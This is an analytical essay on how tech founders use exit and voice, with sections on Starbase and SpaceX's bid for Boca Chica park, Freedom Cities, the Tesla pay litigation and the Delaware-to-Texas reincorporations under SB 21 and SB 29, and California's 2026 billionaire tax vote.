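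Garcia (2026) reported in *Parks commissioners to consider sale of Boca Chica Park to SpaceX* that officials revived the proposal on 3 December. They scheduled a closed briefing for 11 December, with no vote, at which staff would ask permission to start the public notice and comment process. In the meeting notice, they gave SpaceX's own activity as one reason for the sale, writing that frequent launches and other industrial activity had made the park "increasingly challenging to manage and protect".

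SpaceX argues for the purchase on the grounds that the land has little recreational value and that owning it would make the launch site more secure. It has offered to protect 600 acres permanently and suggests that the state spend the proceeds on better parkland, according to Focal News' *Texas Parks Commission to Weigh SpaceX Bid for 1,300 Acres* (2026). It also says the beach is not for sale and will stay public. SpaceX is building a $24 billion data centre near Brownsville that has created more than 3,000 construction jobs. Weilbacher (2026) notes that county leaders cite SpaceX's own estimate of more than $13 billion in local economic impact between 2024 and 2026. A poor county has good reason to want that investment, regardless of who runs the nearest town.

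### When the employer is also the town

Many Starbase residents work for SpaceX, some live in houses it owns, and the city's first leaders all had ties to the company. Residents who argue with the mayor may therefore worry about their jobs or homes, as they wouldn't in most towns. The game by Clark and colleagues helps to show how this worry can keep people quiet even when a complaint would succeed.

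Suppose a resident wants a noisy road moved, which is worth 1 to her, and the city would agree if she asked. In an ordinary town, asking takes an evening at a meeting, which she values at 0.1, so she gains 0.9. In a company town, she may also fear a 5 per cent chance of losing her job and home, which are together worth 30 to her. That expected loss of 1.5 would leave her 0.6 worse off if she asked, so she says nothing and the officials never learn that the road bothers her.

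SpaceX is not known to have punished anyone over city business, but in 2022 it dismissed several employees who had circulated an open letter criticising Musk, so a cautious employee might well hesitate to object. The secret ballot lowers the risk, but it also makes it hard for dissenters to find one another. One woman who voted against incorporation told reporters she was sure that she and her partner were the only ones, when in fact six people had voted against it.

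Employees do have some leverage, because many could find work elsewhere and SpaceX has to persuade engineers to live in a remote place. Starbase's manager told the county that incorporation would help make it "a world class place to live", and the company has good reason to want that. The arrangement is worse for people outside the city who use the beach. They cannot vote in Starbase or threaten to resign from SpaceX, so they have to rely on the county, the state and the courts. They are still better off than Próspera's neighbours in one respect, because Texas lawmakers could take back the power over the beach without facing an investment treaty claim.

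### Freedom Cities

Starbase must follow the same federal rules as any other city, whereas a Freedom City would be exempt from many of them. In 2023 Donald Trump, then a candidate for president, proposed a contest to charter up to ten new cities on federal land. Investors including Thiel and Andreessen took up the idea, as did the Charter Cities Institute, the Frontier Foundation and the housing centre of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Dwell's *“Freedom Cities” Won’t Solve the Housing Crisis* reports that the American Enterprise Institute's centre helped write an April 2025 letter asking the White House to sell 600 square miles of federal land and ease regulation there.

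The advocates' main complaint is delay. In *Freedom Cities*, a proposal from the Charter Cities Institute, Lutter argues that environmental reviews of major public works often take four to six years and that licensing a new reactor design can take more than ten years. Lutter would waive reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act and let agency heads waive or speed up other rules, including those for drugs and drones. Nuclear licensing would take 12 to 18 months, and housing permits would take 60 days. He estimates that ten cities would attract at least $94 billion of direct investment and create about 770,000 jobs. Those figures assume that companies would come, but much federal land is far from existing cities and short of water.

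Private landowners could also opt in and be freed from local zoning. An owner could then exit the town's rules without moving away, and the neighbours would have to live with whatever got built. Lutter has a reasonable answer on housing. Existing residents often use their voice to block new homes, and the people who would have moved into those homes have no vote in the town.

Tom W. Bell, a law professor, drafted a Freedom Cities Act. The draft that Dwell describes would create federal enclaves with relief from rules enforced by the Environmental Protection Agency and the Internal Revenue Service, and from the Fair Labor Standards Act, which covers minimum wages and overtime. Developers would apply to "establish, operate, and maintain" the cities. A board drawn from the Commerce, Treasury and Interior departments would choose among the applications and could waive or adjust federal regulations.

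The draft would bar residents from voting in state elections. Courts might strike this down, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1970 that Maryland could not deny the vote to people living on a federal medical campus who were still affected by its laws. If the provision survived, residents would have little formal say over the board except through federal politics, and the draft leaves much of the city's own government unclear. They could still leave, as residents could in Yarvin's proposal.

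As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed such an act, and no Freedom City is known to have opened. The similarly named Freedom to Build Act is a housing bill, not a plan for privately run cities. It would give towns that loosen their building rules priority for existing federal housing grants, according to the Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty Introduces “Freedom to Build Act” to Make Housing Affordable Again* (2026). A House version, listed as U.S. Congress' *Freedom to Build Act* (2026), followed in July.

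### From leaving Washington to working with it

While these plans moved slowly, several of their supporters gained influence over the existing government. Technology billionaires gave nearly $400 million to Trump's 2024 campaign, by Atal and colleagues' count, and Musk was by far the largest donor.

Andreessen, who had supported Democrats for years, told the New York Times why he had changed sides. He said that under an unwritten "Deal", founders made fortunes, gave the money away, held liberal views and won public admiration. In his account, the Deal broke down in the 2010s as graduates of leading universities became hostile to capitalism and technology, and the Biden administration then proved more radical than he had expected. In May 2024 he and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, met senior White House staff. Andreessen says they were told that the government planned to pick two or three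 large technology companies to regulate in the interest of national security, and might classify AI research. They decided to back Trump in the car park afterwards.

González quotes this account in *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants*, an openly hostile essay, but considers it incomplete, pointing to the interest Andreessen and Thiel had shown in Yarvin's and Srinivasan's ideas. The account is also one side's memory of a private meeting. But if Andreessen did fear that the government would shut smaller companies out of AI, he had a business reason to change sides, whatever he thought of Yarvin.

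Musk went furthest into government. In early 2025 he led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House effort to cut federal jobs and spending. González thinks DOGE followed Yarvin's proposal to "retire all government employees", but cutting the civil service is an old conservative aim, so the resemblance is weak evidence. Fortune reported that Musk also spent more than 20 million dollars on a failed attempt to influence Wisconsin's Supreme Court elections. He left the government after a few months. González attributes his departure to protests and a boycott of Tesla, whose profits had fallen sharply, but Musk's type of appointment was limited to 130 days a year.

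Some of the same people also sell to the government. Thiel co-founded Palantir, a data-analysis company, and by 2024 nearly half its revenue was public money. Thiel's and Andreessen's investment firms both backed Anduril, which has won Pentagon contracts worth billions. The programme at Starbase is under contract with NASA and the Defense Department, according to CBS News.

### Contractors or rulers

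Before the 2024 election, the historian Quinn Slobodian argued in Project Syndicate that leading techno-libertarians oppose the state only as long as it is not making them richer. Early in 2017, Srinivasan deleted his Twitter history while the incoming Trump administration was considering him to lead the Food and Drug Administration. Thiel wanted to escape politics in 2009 but spoke at the Republican convention in 2016. Andreessen published a 5,000-word manifesto in 2023 in which he mentioned the state only as an enemy, while his firm spent more on lobbying than other venture funds and backed companies seeking government contracts. Slobodian calls such people "techno-contractors" and regards the talk of exit as a form of free-riding.

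Slobodian is right that tech elites' conduct changed, but money may not be the only reason. Someone who thinks the drug regulator is too slow could want to run it in order to change it. Even Nozick's minimal state would need to buy defence, so a libertarian can sell it software without contradiction. Slobodian himself cites a 2020 preface to *The Sovereign Individual* in which Thiel named the rise of China and advances in AI as developments the book had missed. Thiel may have concluded that technology companies needed a strong state on their side.

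In her introduction to the collection by Atal and colleagues, Maha Rafi Atal says she thinks the founders want more than contracts. She sees dismantling public services as a way to consolidate power and use the state's authority for private ends, even when supporters call it exit. She compares the founders with the East India Company and other early corporations that governed territory. She argues that the founders buy land as private property, then use the state to gain the power to govern it. Many founders also hold special shares that give them control of their companies, so other shareholders cannot easily stop them from pursuing political aims at the expense of profit.

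Starbase closely fits the part of the argument about land, since SpaceX bought the houses, its employees voted to make a city, and the legislature gave that city power over a public beach. The wider claim is less secure because Nevada's plan collapsed, Freedom Cities have made little visible progress, and Musk lost in Wisconsin and soon left Washington. In the same collection, Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler describe governments making demands on technology companies as they compete with China. The Trump administration, for example, reprimanded Apple for moving production to India and Vietnam instead of the United States.

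The public quarrel between Musk and Trump in June 2025 suggests mutual dependence more than the control Atal describes. Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts, and Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the Dragon spacecraft, which NASA used to carry astronauts to the space station. Musk withdrew the threat within hours, but each man could have hurt the other badly.

Slobodian and Atal help distinguish leaving a state from gaining control within it. A founder who emigrates escapes many of the state's rules but usually loses influence over the people who remain. A founder who gains control within the state can change the rules for everyone and still use its courts, contracts and army. Starbase combines the two, because SpaceX escaped the county's control over beach closures without leaving Texas, and people still governed by the county have to accept the result.

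### The voice that critics asked for

Critics of exit had complained that founders were abandoning common institutions instead of helping to repair them. Tech elites can reasonably reply that donating, lobbying and serving in government are lawful ways of taking part. By his own account, Andreessen went to the White House, disliked what he heard and supported the other candidate, much as any voter might. Wealthy technology investors such as Reid Hoffman and Dustin Moskovitz continued to support liberal causes, and calling their donations participation but Musk's a seizure of power would be inconsistent. Large donations also don't always win elections, as Musk found when the candidate he backed lost Wisconsin's 2025 Supreme Court race.

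The reply works better for a donation than for the beach law. Hirschman valued the keen parents because their complaints would improve the school for everyone. SpaceX used its voice to move a decision away from officials elected by the whole county, which left other people with less voice. A critic can object to that without wishing Musk had stayed out of politics.

Musk's position at DOGE raises a similar difficulty. He had influence over the budgets and staff of agencies that regulated his companies or bought from them. A fisherman who objects to the closures at Boca Chica can write to the Federal Aviation Administration but has no such influence over its staff. The White House said Musk would excuse himself if a conflict of interest arose.

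## Companies that move their legal home from Delaware to Texas

A company can also leave a state by changing its legal home, which lawyers call reincorporation. Every American company incorporates in one state, and that state's law governs how its managers and shareholders deal with each other, wherever its offices and factories are. Tesla reincorporated from Delaware to Texas in June 2024, less than five months after a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package, and SpaceX made the same move that year.

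Delaware has long been the usual choice. About two-thirds of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, have their legal home there, according to Hoggatt, Litowitz and Peppers in *Is "DExit" real?* They attribute its popularity to a large body of past decisions and to the Court of Chancery, a specialised court whose judges decide company disputes without a jury. The annual franchise tax that companies pay to be incorporated in Delaware supplies roughly 30 per cent of the state's general revenue. Because the state earns so much from these companies and they can leave by filing papers, it has good reason to listen to the people who decide whether they stay.

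### What shareholders can do

Shareholders who dislike a company's management can sell their shares, which is the simplest form of exit. But they often sell too late to avoid a loss, because the price falls as soon as other investors hear bad news. A fund that tracks a stock index generally has to keep its shares while the company stays in the index.

Shareholders can also use voice. They vote on directors, on mergers and usually on reincorporation. They can ask to inspect the company's records, which is often how they find out whether they have a case. They can also bring a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, typically because the directors who would normally decide whether to sue are the ones accused. Any money recovered goes to the company.

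A small shareholder has very little financial reason to sue on the company's behalf. Someone with 0.001 per cent of the shares who wins back $1 billion for the company is only $10,000 better off. But lawyers take these cases at their own expense in return for a fee if they win, so a person with almost no shares can challenge a powerful chief executive in a suit over billions. Companies that have left Delaware complain that this also encourages weak claims, and the other shareholders bear the cost of fighting them.

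### The Tesla pay case

The Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025) sets out the history of the best-known example. In 2018 Tesla's board granted Musk options to buy shares equal to 12 per cent of the company, in twelve instalments. To earn each instalment, Musk needed Tesla to meet a revenue or profit target and reach a set market value, which started at $100 billion and rose by $50 billion each time to $650 billion. Shareholders approved the grant with 73 per cent of the votes cast, excluding the shares of Musk and his brother.

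That June a shareholder sued Musk and the directors. He owned nine shares, according to the Cape Gazette's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Chancery Court's Tesla decision* (2025). At the price Tesla had used to set the options, his shares were worth about $3,150.

Musk had earned all the options by January 2023. A year later Kathaleen McCormick, the head of the Court of Chancery, cancelled the award, which was worth about $56 billion. Musk held only 21.9 per cent of the votes, but she found that he had controlled this particular deal. He had set its pace, and she saw no evidence that the board had bargained with him over its size. Tesla had also failed to tell shareholders about some directors' conflicts of interest. She therefore applied Delaware's strictest test, entire fairness, which required the defendants to prove that both the price and the process were fair, and she ruled that they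 had not done so.

Musk announced that Tesla would hold an immediate vote on moving to Texas. The board gave the question to a committee of two directors, one of whom soon stepped down over concerns about his independence. The remaining director recommended the move and asked shareholders to approve the old pay plan again. Shareholders approved both on 13 June 2024. The move won 63 per cent, according to *DExit Trends*, a running count by the economic consultancy Analysis Group.

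Tesla then asked McCormick to reverse her decision because of the second vote. She refused in December 2024, reasoning that defendants who have lost a trial cannot create new facts to change the result. She also found the documents for the second vote misleading and awarded the plaintiff's lawyers $345 million.

A year later the Delaware Supreme Court gave Musk his options back. Its five judges had "varying views" on whether he and the directors had done wrong, so they ruled only on the remedy. A court can cancel a deal only if it can return both sides to where they started, and nobody could return Musk's six years of work. McCormick had counted the tens of billions Musk gained on shares he already owned as compensation, but Tesla had not given him those shares in exchange for this work. The plaintiff could have asked for a smaller remedy but sought only full cancellation. He received $1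 in damages, and his lawyers would get four times their usual hourly fees, according to Bell, Kristy and Grasso in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission*.

Musk recovered his pay by appealing in Delaware, the state Tesla had left, which is voice in Hirschman's terms. The plaintiff had feared that Tesla would use the move to escape the judgment, but Tesla assured the court that the move, which mattered for later disputes, would not affect existing liabilities or the law that applied to them.

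The judges behind the reversal relied on an old rule about cancelling contracts, and they might have applied it the same way if no company had left. *Open for Business*, by Bell, Kristy and colleagues, places the reversal among several steps that protect Delaware's reputation with business, but the legislature's actions are much better evidence that the threat of exit had an effect.

### Delaware rewrites its rules

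In March 2025, Delaware passed SB 21, a law that mainly concerns deals between a company and a controlling shareholder, such as a founder who sells the company another business he owns. The founder is then on both sides of the deal, and the directors may owe him their seats.

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026) explains that a controller who wanted to avoid the entire fairness test used to need approval from both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders. The court set this rule for buyouts in 2014 and confirmed in 2024 that it also covered other deals that gave a controller something the other shareholders did not get. A judge would usually dismiss a suit early if the deal had both approvals, but defendants faced a long and expensive case if it had only one.

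Under SB 21, either approval is enough, except when the controller is buying out the other shareholders. The law also narrows who counts as a controller. Someone without a majority of the votes, or the right to choose a majority of the board, now needs at least a third of the votes and real power over the company's management. McCormick could not have treated Musk as a controller under the new law, because he held only 21.9 per cent of Tesla. SB 21 also limits which records shareholders can inspect, which makes it harder to gather evidence before they sue.

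Thomas Rutledge's case shows what this meant for shareholders in a company that stayed in Delaware. He owned shares in Clearway Energy, which had bought an interest in an Idaho wind project from its majority shareholder for $117 million. Rutledge thought the price was too high. A committee of directors had approved the purchase, but the other shareholders had not voted on it. Under the old rules, he could have made the defendants litigate whether the deal was fair. SB 21 also applied to earlier deals unless a suit was already pending by 17 February 2025, and Rutledge sued about six weeks after the governor signed it. If the committee met the law's conditions, he could no longer win damages.

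A shareholder challenged Delaware's SB 21, arguing that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken away part of the Court of Chancery's power and destroyed a claim he already had. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments in February 2026. It said that the Court of Chancery could still hear his case and that a shareholder has no right to expect the law to stay the same. The court upheld SB 21 but did not address whether it was good for shareholders.

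Companies' power to leave clearly influenced SB 21. Potter Anderson, the firm that defended the law for the state, writes that lawmakers passed it amid concern that companies might relocate, and that supporters stressed the need to protect franchise revenue. The Senate approved it 20–0 and the House 32–7. Delaware lawmakers had overruled the state's judges before. For example, after a 1985 decision made directors personally liable, they let companies shield directors from some claims. So lawmakers might have acted on the 2024 ruling even without an exodus, though perhaps less quickly.

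The episode fits the game by Clark and colleagues, with Delaware as a state that depends on citizens who can credibly threaten to leave. Most companies got the benefit without leaving. Jetley and Mulford report in *DExit* that the Latin American online retailer MercadoLibre withdrew a planned move to Texas after SB 21 passed. But boards and controlling shareholders decided whether to stay or go, while shareholders like Rutledge lost legal rights. Those shareholders may gain if their companies spend less on pointless lawsuits, but they lose if controllers now get better prices at their expense. It is too early to know which effect is larger.

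Delaware's judges had also made it easier to leave. TripAdvisor's shareholders approved a move to Nevada in 2023, but only because Greg Maffei controlled about 43 per cent of the votes. Other shareholders sued, arguing that he would benefit from Nevada's weaker rules on lawsuits. The Court of Chancery agreed that the move should face the fairness test. Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the ruling in February 2025 because no particular lawsuit was expected and the benefit was too speculative.

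### Texas and the 3 per cent threshold

Texas opened a specialised business court in September 2024 and passed SB 29 in May 2025. The law puts into statute the business judgment rule, under which courts presume that directors acted properly. It allows companies to rule out jury trials in internal disputes, and it keeps most emails and text messages out of the records that shareholders can demand. It also lets a company set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3 per cent of its shares, for bringing a derivative suit.

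Tesla was worth $581.9 billion when it moved, so a shareholder would have needed about $17.5 billion of stock to hold 3 per cent. The plaintiff in the pay case, who held nine shares, would have needed about 5.07 million, going by the number of shares in January 2018. If shareholders could pool their holdings, it would take more than 17,000 of them with $1 million each.

Tesla has adopted the threshold, according to the SMU Corporate Governance Initiative's *Cross-firm empirical evidence* (2026). The study confirmed only two other adoptions among the 19 Texas-bound companies it analysed, by the department store chain Dillard's and by United States Antimony. A company can therefore move to Texas without closing off these suits. But Tesla's shareholders voted to move eleven months before Texas created the threshold, so they accepted the state's future company law without knowing what it would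 be.

Supporters can say that the threshold stops people with almost nothing at stake from taking over a claim that belongs to the whole company. That fairly describes how nine shares led to a five-day trial and a $345 million fee award. But The Texas Lawbook, a legal news publication, writes that at SpaceX the threshold would make derivative suits practically unavailable to almost everyone except Musk and the largest institutions. Those institutions hold shares in thousands of companies and seldom bring such suits.

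### SpaceX's terms for new shareholders

SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, raising about $85 billion at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Texas as the company's legal home and Starbase as its address. Musk's special shares carry ten votes each, and he held about 85 per cent of the votes before the offering. Only the owners of those special shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman, which according to Fortune (2026) means that only Musk can remove himself.

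SpaceX also adopted the 3 per cent threshold. Estimates of its dollar value differ because the company's expected valuation kept rising. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* put it at roughly $37 billion, and Fortune at $45 billion. It comes to about $53 billion at the valuation SpaceX achieved.

Shareholders must bring most other claims individually. Under the bylaws, disputes go first to the Texas Business Court and otherwise to private arbitration, with other Texas courts as a last resort, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026). Shareholders give up jury trials. They also give up class actions in any forum, so people with the same complaint cannot sue together. Sen, Kerber and McGee, reporting for Reuters, note that these terms protect Musk and the banks that handled the sale as well as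 the company.

The ban on class actions may matter more to ordinary shareholders than the arbitration. If a misleading statement costs 100,000 shareholders $2,000 each, together they have lost $200 million, enough to pay for a serious case. But if each has to claim separately and preparing a claim costs $30,000, none of them has a financial reason to file one.

SpaceX probably could not have used the same terms in Delaware. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales, had long discouraged companies from forcing investors to arbitrate their claims, but dropped its opposition in September 2025. Delaware had weakened other protections for small shareholders, but it had just required companies to let shareholders bring such claims in at least one court in the state. The SEC's chairman said he was disappointed, and Chekroun, Bansal and Bansal (2026), in *The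 Delaware Paradigm, Part Three*, expect a legal fight over whether federal arbitration law overrides the requirement.

Pension officials in New York and California objected to SpaceX's terms before the sale. The Council of Institutional Investors, which has asked for one vote per share since 1985, also objected in a letter to the company on 9 June (CII, 2026). They had little leverage because investors were eager to buy. SpaceX can reply that buyers who disliked the terms could offer less or stay away, whereas Tesla's shareholders already owned their shares when the rules changed. This is a good answer for someone choosing individual stocks, but it is weaker for a worker whose pension fund tracks an index, because the fund buys whatever the index includes.

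### How many companies have left

From January 2024 to 1 July 2026, 33 public companies worth at least $250 million moved their legal home out of Delaware, and five moved in. Analysis Group reports a net loss of 27, but its own figures add up to 28. In 2022 and 2023, by contrast, only one left and five moved in. The number leaving is still small compared with the 3,579 American companies of that size listed on the two main exchanges, most of which have their legal home in Delaware.

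New companies show little sign of abandoning Delaware. The state attracted 87 per cent of new listings above the same size in the first half of 2026, up from 77 per cent in 2025. Its share by market value was only 7 per cent, almost entirely because SpaceX was so much larger than the others.

Many of the companies leaving Delaware have a dominant shareholder. In six of the twelve departures in the first half of 2026, one holder had more than a third of the votes. Michael Dell, for example, had 78 per cent at Dell Technologies. Jetley and Mulford had found the same in 10 of the 16 departures up to mid-2025. Samsara, a software company whose two founders together held 77 per cent of the votes, moved to Nevada by written consent, without a shareholders' meeting. The other shareholders could object but did not have enough votes to stop the move.

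Shareholders can block a move to Texas when no single shareholder dominates the vote. Archer Aviation, which develops electric aircraft, proposed moving there in June 2026 and won 30.82 per cent support under the counting rule that applied. Some of the shortfall may be due to shareholders who didn't vote, since many companies require a majority of all shares, not only of those cast. Still, the result shows that a shareholder vote can act as a check. FirstCash, whose largest shareholder held 11 per cent, won approval for its move with 54 per cent support.

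### Better law or friendlier law

Scholars have argued for half a century about whether states that compete for companies write laws that favor managers or laws that also serve shareholders. William Cary, a former chairman of the SEC, argued in 1974 that states were in a race for the bottom, because managers choose where to incorporate and a state that wants the fees will write laws they like. Ralph Winter, then a law professor, replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company with weak legal protections. Its managers would have more trouble raising money and be more likely to lose their jobs in a takeover, so they would choose a state whose law served shareholders too.

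Tiebout's model of towns competing for residents gives Winter's side limited support, because Tiebout's residents each choose their own town, while in a controlled company one person can choose for all the shareholders. The controller also loses money if the shares fall, so he has some reason to care what investors think. But suppose he owns 20 per cent of the shares and holds most of the votes. A rule that costs the company $100 million and brings him $30 million would leave him $10 million better off, because his share of the loss is $20 million.

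Jetley and Mulford found that the reasons companies most often gave for moving were less exposure to lawsuits, clearer rules and lower costs. The savings were sometimes tiny. TripAdvisor, for example, paid about $250,000 a year in Delaware franchise tax. Protection from lawsuits helps shareholders when the suits are baseless and hurts them when the suits are sound. Companies' stated reasons don't show which kind of suit they want to avoid, because hardly any company would admit to wanting protection from sound ones.

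ExxonMobil's move to Texas is evidence against the view that states compete only to please controlling shareholders. The company moved its legal home from New Jersey on 1 July 2026 with 71 per cent support. Its largest shareholder, the fund manager Vanguard, held only 9 per cent. Exxon's headquarters were already in Texas. Its shareholders presumably saw some advantage in the move, or at least no great harm.

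Chekroun and colleagues suggest that both sides may be right about different companies. They expect Delaware to keep companies with many small shareholders, who value its experienced judges, while Nevada and Texas attract companies with controlling shareholders. The departures broadly fit this prediction. SB 21 fits less well, because it changed Delaware's rules in favour of controlling shareholders for all companies incorporated there.

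If investors thought a move would hurt a company, its shares should have fallen when the move was announced. The SMU Corporate Governance Initiative tested this with 47 announcements. For each company, it used about a year of earlier prices to estimate how the shares normally moved with the market, then measured how far the price change on the day of the announcement differed from what that estimate predicted. The average difference was −0.22 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.86 per cent.

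Dividing that spread by the square root of 47 gives a standard error of about 0.42 percentage points for the average. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 1.1 per cent to a rise of 0.6 per cent. By the study's own calculation, it could reliably detect only effects of about 1.1 points or more, whereas earlier research on company rules usually finds effects of 0.2 to 0.5. With prices this variable, detecting an effect of half a point would take about 250 announcements. An effect of that size would still matter, since it amounts to $250 million for a company worth $50 billion.

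The sample has other weaknesses. It includes only companies that announced a move, and those that expected an angry reaction may have quietly dropped the idea. News can also leak early, as when Musk posted about leaving Delaware months before Tesla filed its formal proposal. The announcement dates for 30 of the 49 companies originally in the sample still needed a manual check, after earlier checks had found some dates wrong by months.

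Even a larger sample would not capture all of the harm Cary feared, because the study compares a company's value before and after it announces that it will leave Delaware. If Delaware weakens its own rules to keep companies, shareholders have less to lose when a company moves to Texas. The company's share price may then hardly change, even though shareholders in both states have lost protection.

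## California's billionaire tax vote of 2026

Founders have to move house to escape a state's taxes, which takes more than the paperwork a company files to leave Delaware. Several of California's richest residents moved, or tried to, because of Proposition 40, a November 2026 ballot measure that would have taxed their fortunes. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, also gave about $102 million to the campaign against it. Voters rejected the tax and approved Proposition 42, which restricts similar taxes in future.

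Proposition 40 proposed a one-time 5 per cent tax on the worldwide net worth of anyone who had more than $1 billion and lived in California on 1 January 2026. According to the California Secretary of State's official voter guide, *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*, billionaires would owe the tax in 2027 but could pay over five years at extra cost. The tax would cover shares, private businesses, art and intellectual property, but not most real estate and pensions. Ninety per cent of the money would go to health care and the rest mainly to education and food assistance. A health workers' union, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, sponsored the measure to make up for federal cuts to health funding.

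Only about 250 known billionaires lived in the state. Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *California Billionaires*, put their combined wealth at $2.3 trillion in July 2026, about half of what California produces in a year. Four men held 41 per cent of it: Brin, his Google co-founder Larry Page, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. As a group, the billionaires paid about $3.2 billion a year in state income tax, or 2.4 per cent of the total. California taxes the gain on a share only when its owner sells, and most of these gains were in shares that the founders had kept. (Emmanuel Saez, one of the three economists, advised on the design of the tax without pay.)

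### A residence date before the vote

A one-time tax gives people a strong reason to leave if they hear of it early enough. Boll and colleagues take their closest evidence from state estate taxes, which also fall due once, at death. In an earlier study, Moretti and Wilson found that these taxes, at an average rate of about 8.25 per cent, cut the number of the 400 richest Americans who die in a state by 35 per cent. Scaled down to a 5 per cent rate, this effect suggests that a well-advertised tax could lose about a fifth of its base.

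The drafters therefore chose a residence date ten months before the vote and only five weeks after they filed the final text. Anyone who lived in California on that day would owe the tax even after moving away. The tax would be based on the person's wealth on 31 December 2026, so a founder who left for Florida in February would still owe California 5 per cent of whatever he gained there that year. Since exit after the residence date would not avoid the tax, billionaires who objected would have to rely on voice.

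Exit remained possible for some, however. The unions had announced the plan on 15 October 2025, which gave people eleven weeks to move. A court might also have ruled that the state could not use a cutoff date already past. Under the measure's text, printed in the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*, judges would then have had to substitute the earliest lawful date, so someone who left in the spring of 2026 might have escaped the tax. The cutoff date also gave people no reason to stay if they feared a second wealth tax more than the first.

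### Who left California

California determines tax residence partly by where people spend their time and keep their personal and business ties, so buying a house elsewhere is not enough to end it. Page has reportedly spent most of his time in Florida since late December 2025, and Boll and colleagues think he is the only one of the four richest who could plausibly argue that he left in time. Croucher (2026) reports in *California's Proposition 40 fell victim to the Billionaires Paradox* that Brin bought a $42 million home on the Nevada side of Lake Tahoe. But Brin was said to divide his time equally between the two states and still worked at Google's offices in Silicon Valley, so he was probably still a California resident in January.

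Peter Thiel's investment office announced in late December that it had moved to Miami. Travis Kalanick, a co-founder of Uber, and Don Hankey, who made his fortune in car loans, also reportedly left because of the tax. All three may have left before the deadline, but press reports do not give enough detail to confirm it.

Some of the departures that opponents cited were weaker examples. Liberty Lens' *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act* states that Zuckerberg announced a move to Florida in February. According to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026), he had bought property there but later said he planned to stay in California for eight years, and Meta agreed to an arrangement that would let him pay the tax and keep his stake. Bove (2026) reported that Huang said he would stay even if the tax passed. Larry Ellison of Oracle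 had left for Hawaii in 2020, long before anyone proposed the tax, although its supporters still counted him as a Californian in their first estimate.

### The campaign and the result

According to Hong (2026), in *Silicon Valley’s richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one*, opponents of Proposition 40 raised $378.4 million to fight it and promote related measures, while its supporters raised $33.5 million. Brin was the largest individual donor, giving $102 million. His money went to Building a Better California, a committee he set up in January, which raised more than $333 million in total.

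That committee also backed the rival measures, which made the opposition's money harder to see. In August, the California Secretary of State's (2026) list of committees formed specifically for or against Proposition 40 showed supporters ahead, $31.4 million to $11.3 million. By then, supporters were accusing Brin of spending more than $57 million.

The tax lost by 52.8 per cent to 47.2. If three voters in every hundred had switched sides, it would have won a majority.

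Proposition 42 bans new taxes on personal property such as business holdings, intellectual property and financial assets. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) reported that it was ahead with 54 per cent of the vote two days after the election, and CBS News (2026) later projected that it had passed. Billionaires contributed $159 million to the campaign for it. Firefighters' and police unions also supported it, and the campaign advertised it as protection for pensions and retirement savings.

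The measure gave opponents a second way to stop the tax. If both propositions had passed and Proposition 42 had received more "yes" votes, the courts could have found that the two propositions conflicted and blocked Proposition 40. In the 9 November count, Proposition 42 had about 450,000 more "yes" votes than Proposition 40.

Anyone who wants to try again to tax assets must now amend the state constitution. But Proposition 40 was itself a constitutional amendment, which needs enough signatures and a simple majority of voters, so the ban restricts lawmakers more than it restricts another union with a petition. Many Democratic leaders had said they wanted the rich to pay more but disliked how Proposition 40 was written. As Yu and colleagues point out, those leaders can no longer offer their own, better-written tax on assets.

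### Estimates that differ by a hundred billion dollars

Voters heard that the tax would raise $100 billion, and also that it would leave the state poorer. Joshua Rauh and Benjamin Jaros, economists at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, predicted the loss. They expected the state to collect about $30 billion from the tax but lose more than that in income tax from people who left. The Legislative Analyst, the state's nonpartisan budget adviser, gave a broad range between the two forecasts.

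| Estimate by | Wealth tax collected | Effect on income tax | Assumption about departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boll and colleagues | About $104 billion | About $0.15 billion lost a year | Avoidance of every kind removes 10 per cent of the base, and departures are temporary |
| Rauh and Jaros | About $30 billion | Losses large enough to leave the state $38.9 billion worse off | Nearly 30 per cent of the base had left, others would follow, and the losses are permanent |
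| Legislative Analyst | Tens of billions | Probably less than $1 billion lost a year | Some billionaires may leave, but their behaviour is hard to predict |

The higher estimate is easy to reproduce. Five per cent of $2,307 billion is about $115 billion, and subtracting a tenth for avoidance leaves $104 billion. If Page, Thiel, Kalanick and Hankey all left in time to escape the tax, Boll and colleagues' figure falls to $89 billion, with Page accounting for most of the drop.

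In an earlier version of their estimate, the Hoover economists forecast $40 billion. They started with the supporters' estimate and removed directly owned homes and people who no longer lived in California, such as Ellison, which left $94.2 billion. Removing six people who had publicly left since the announcement reduced this to $67.5 billion. European research suggested that total departures would be nearly double those already announced, so they lowered the forecast to about $40 billion. Their later estimate of $30 billion also allowed for the chance that a court would strike the tax down.

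Much of this gap depends on whether Page and Brin left in time, since they held almost a quarter of the wealth. Boll and colleagues have the better argument on Brin, who was still working in California. But their 10 per cent allowance for avoidance looks too small, because Page's departure alone would exceed it. $89 billion is the safer of their own figures.

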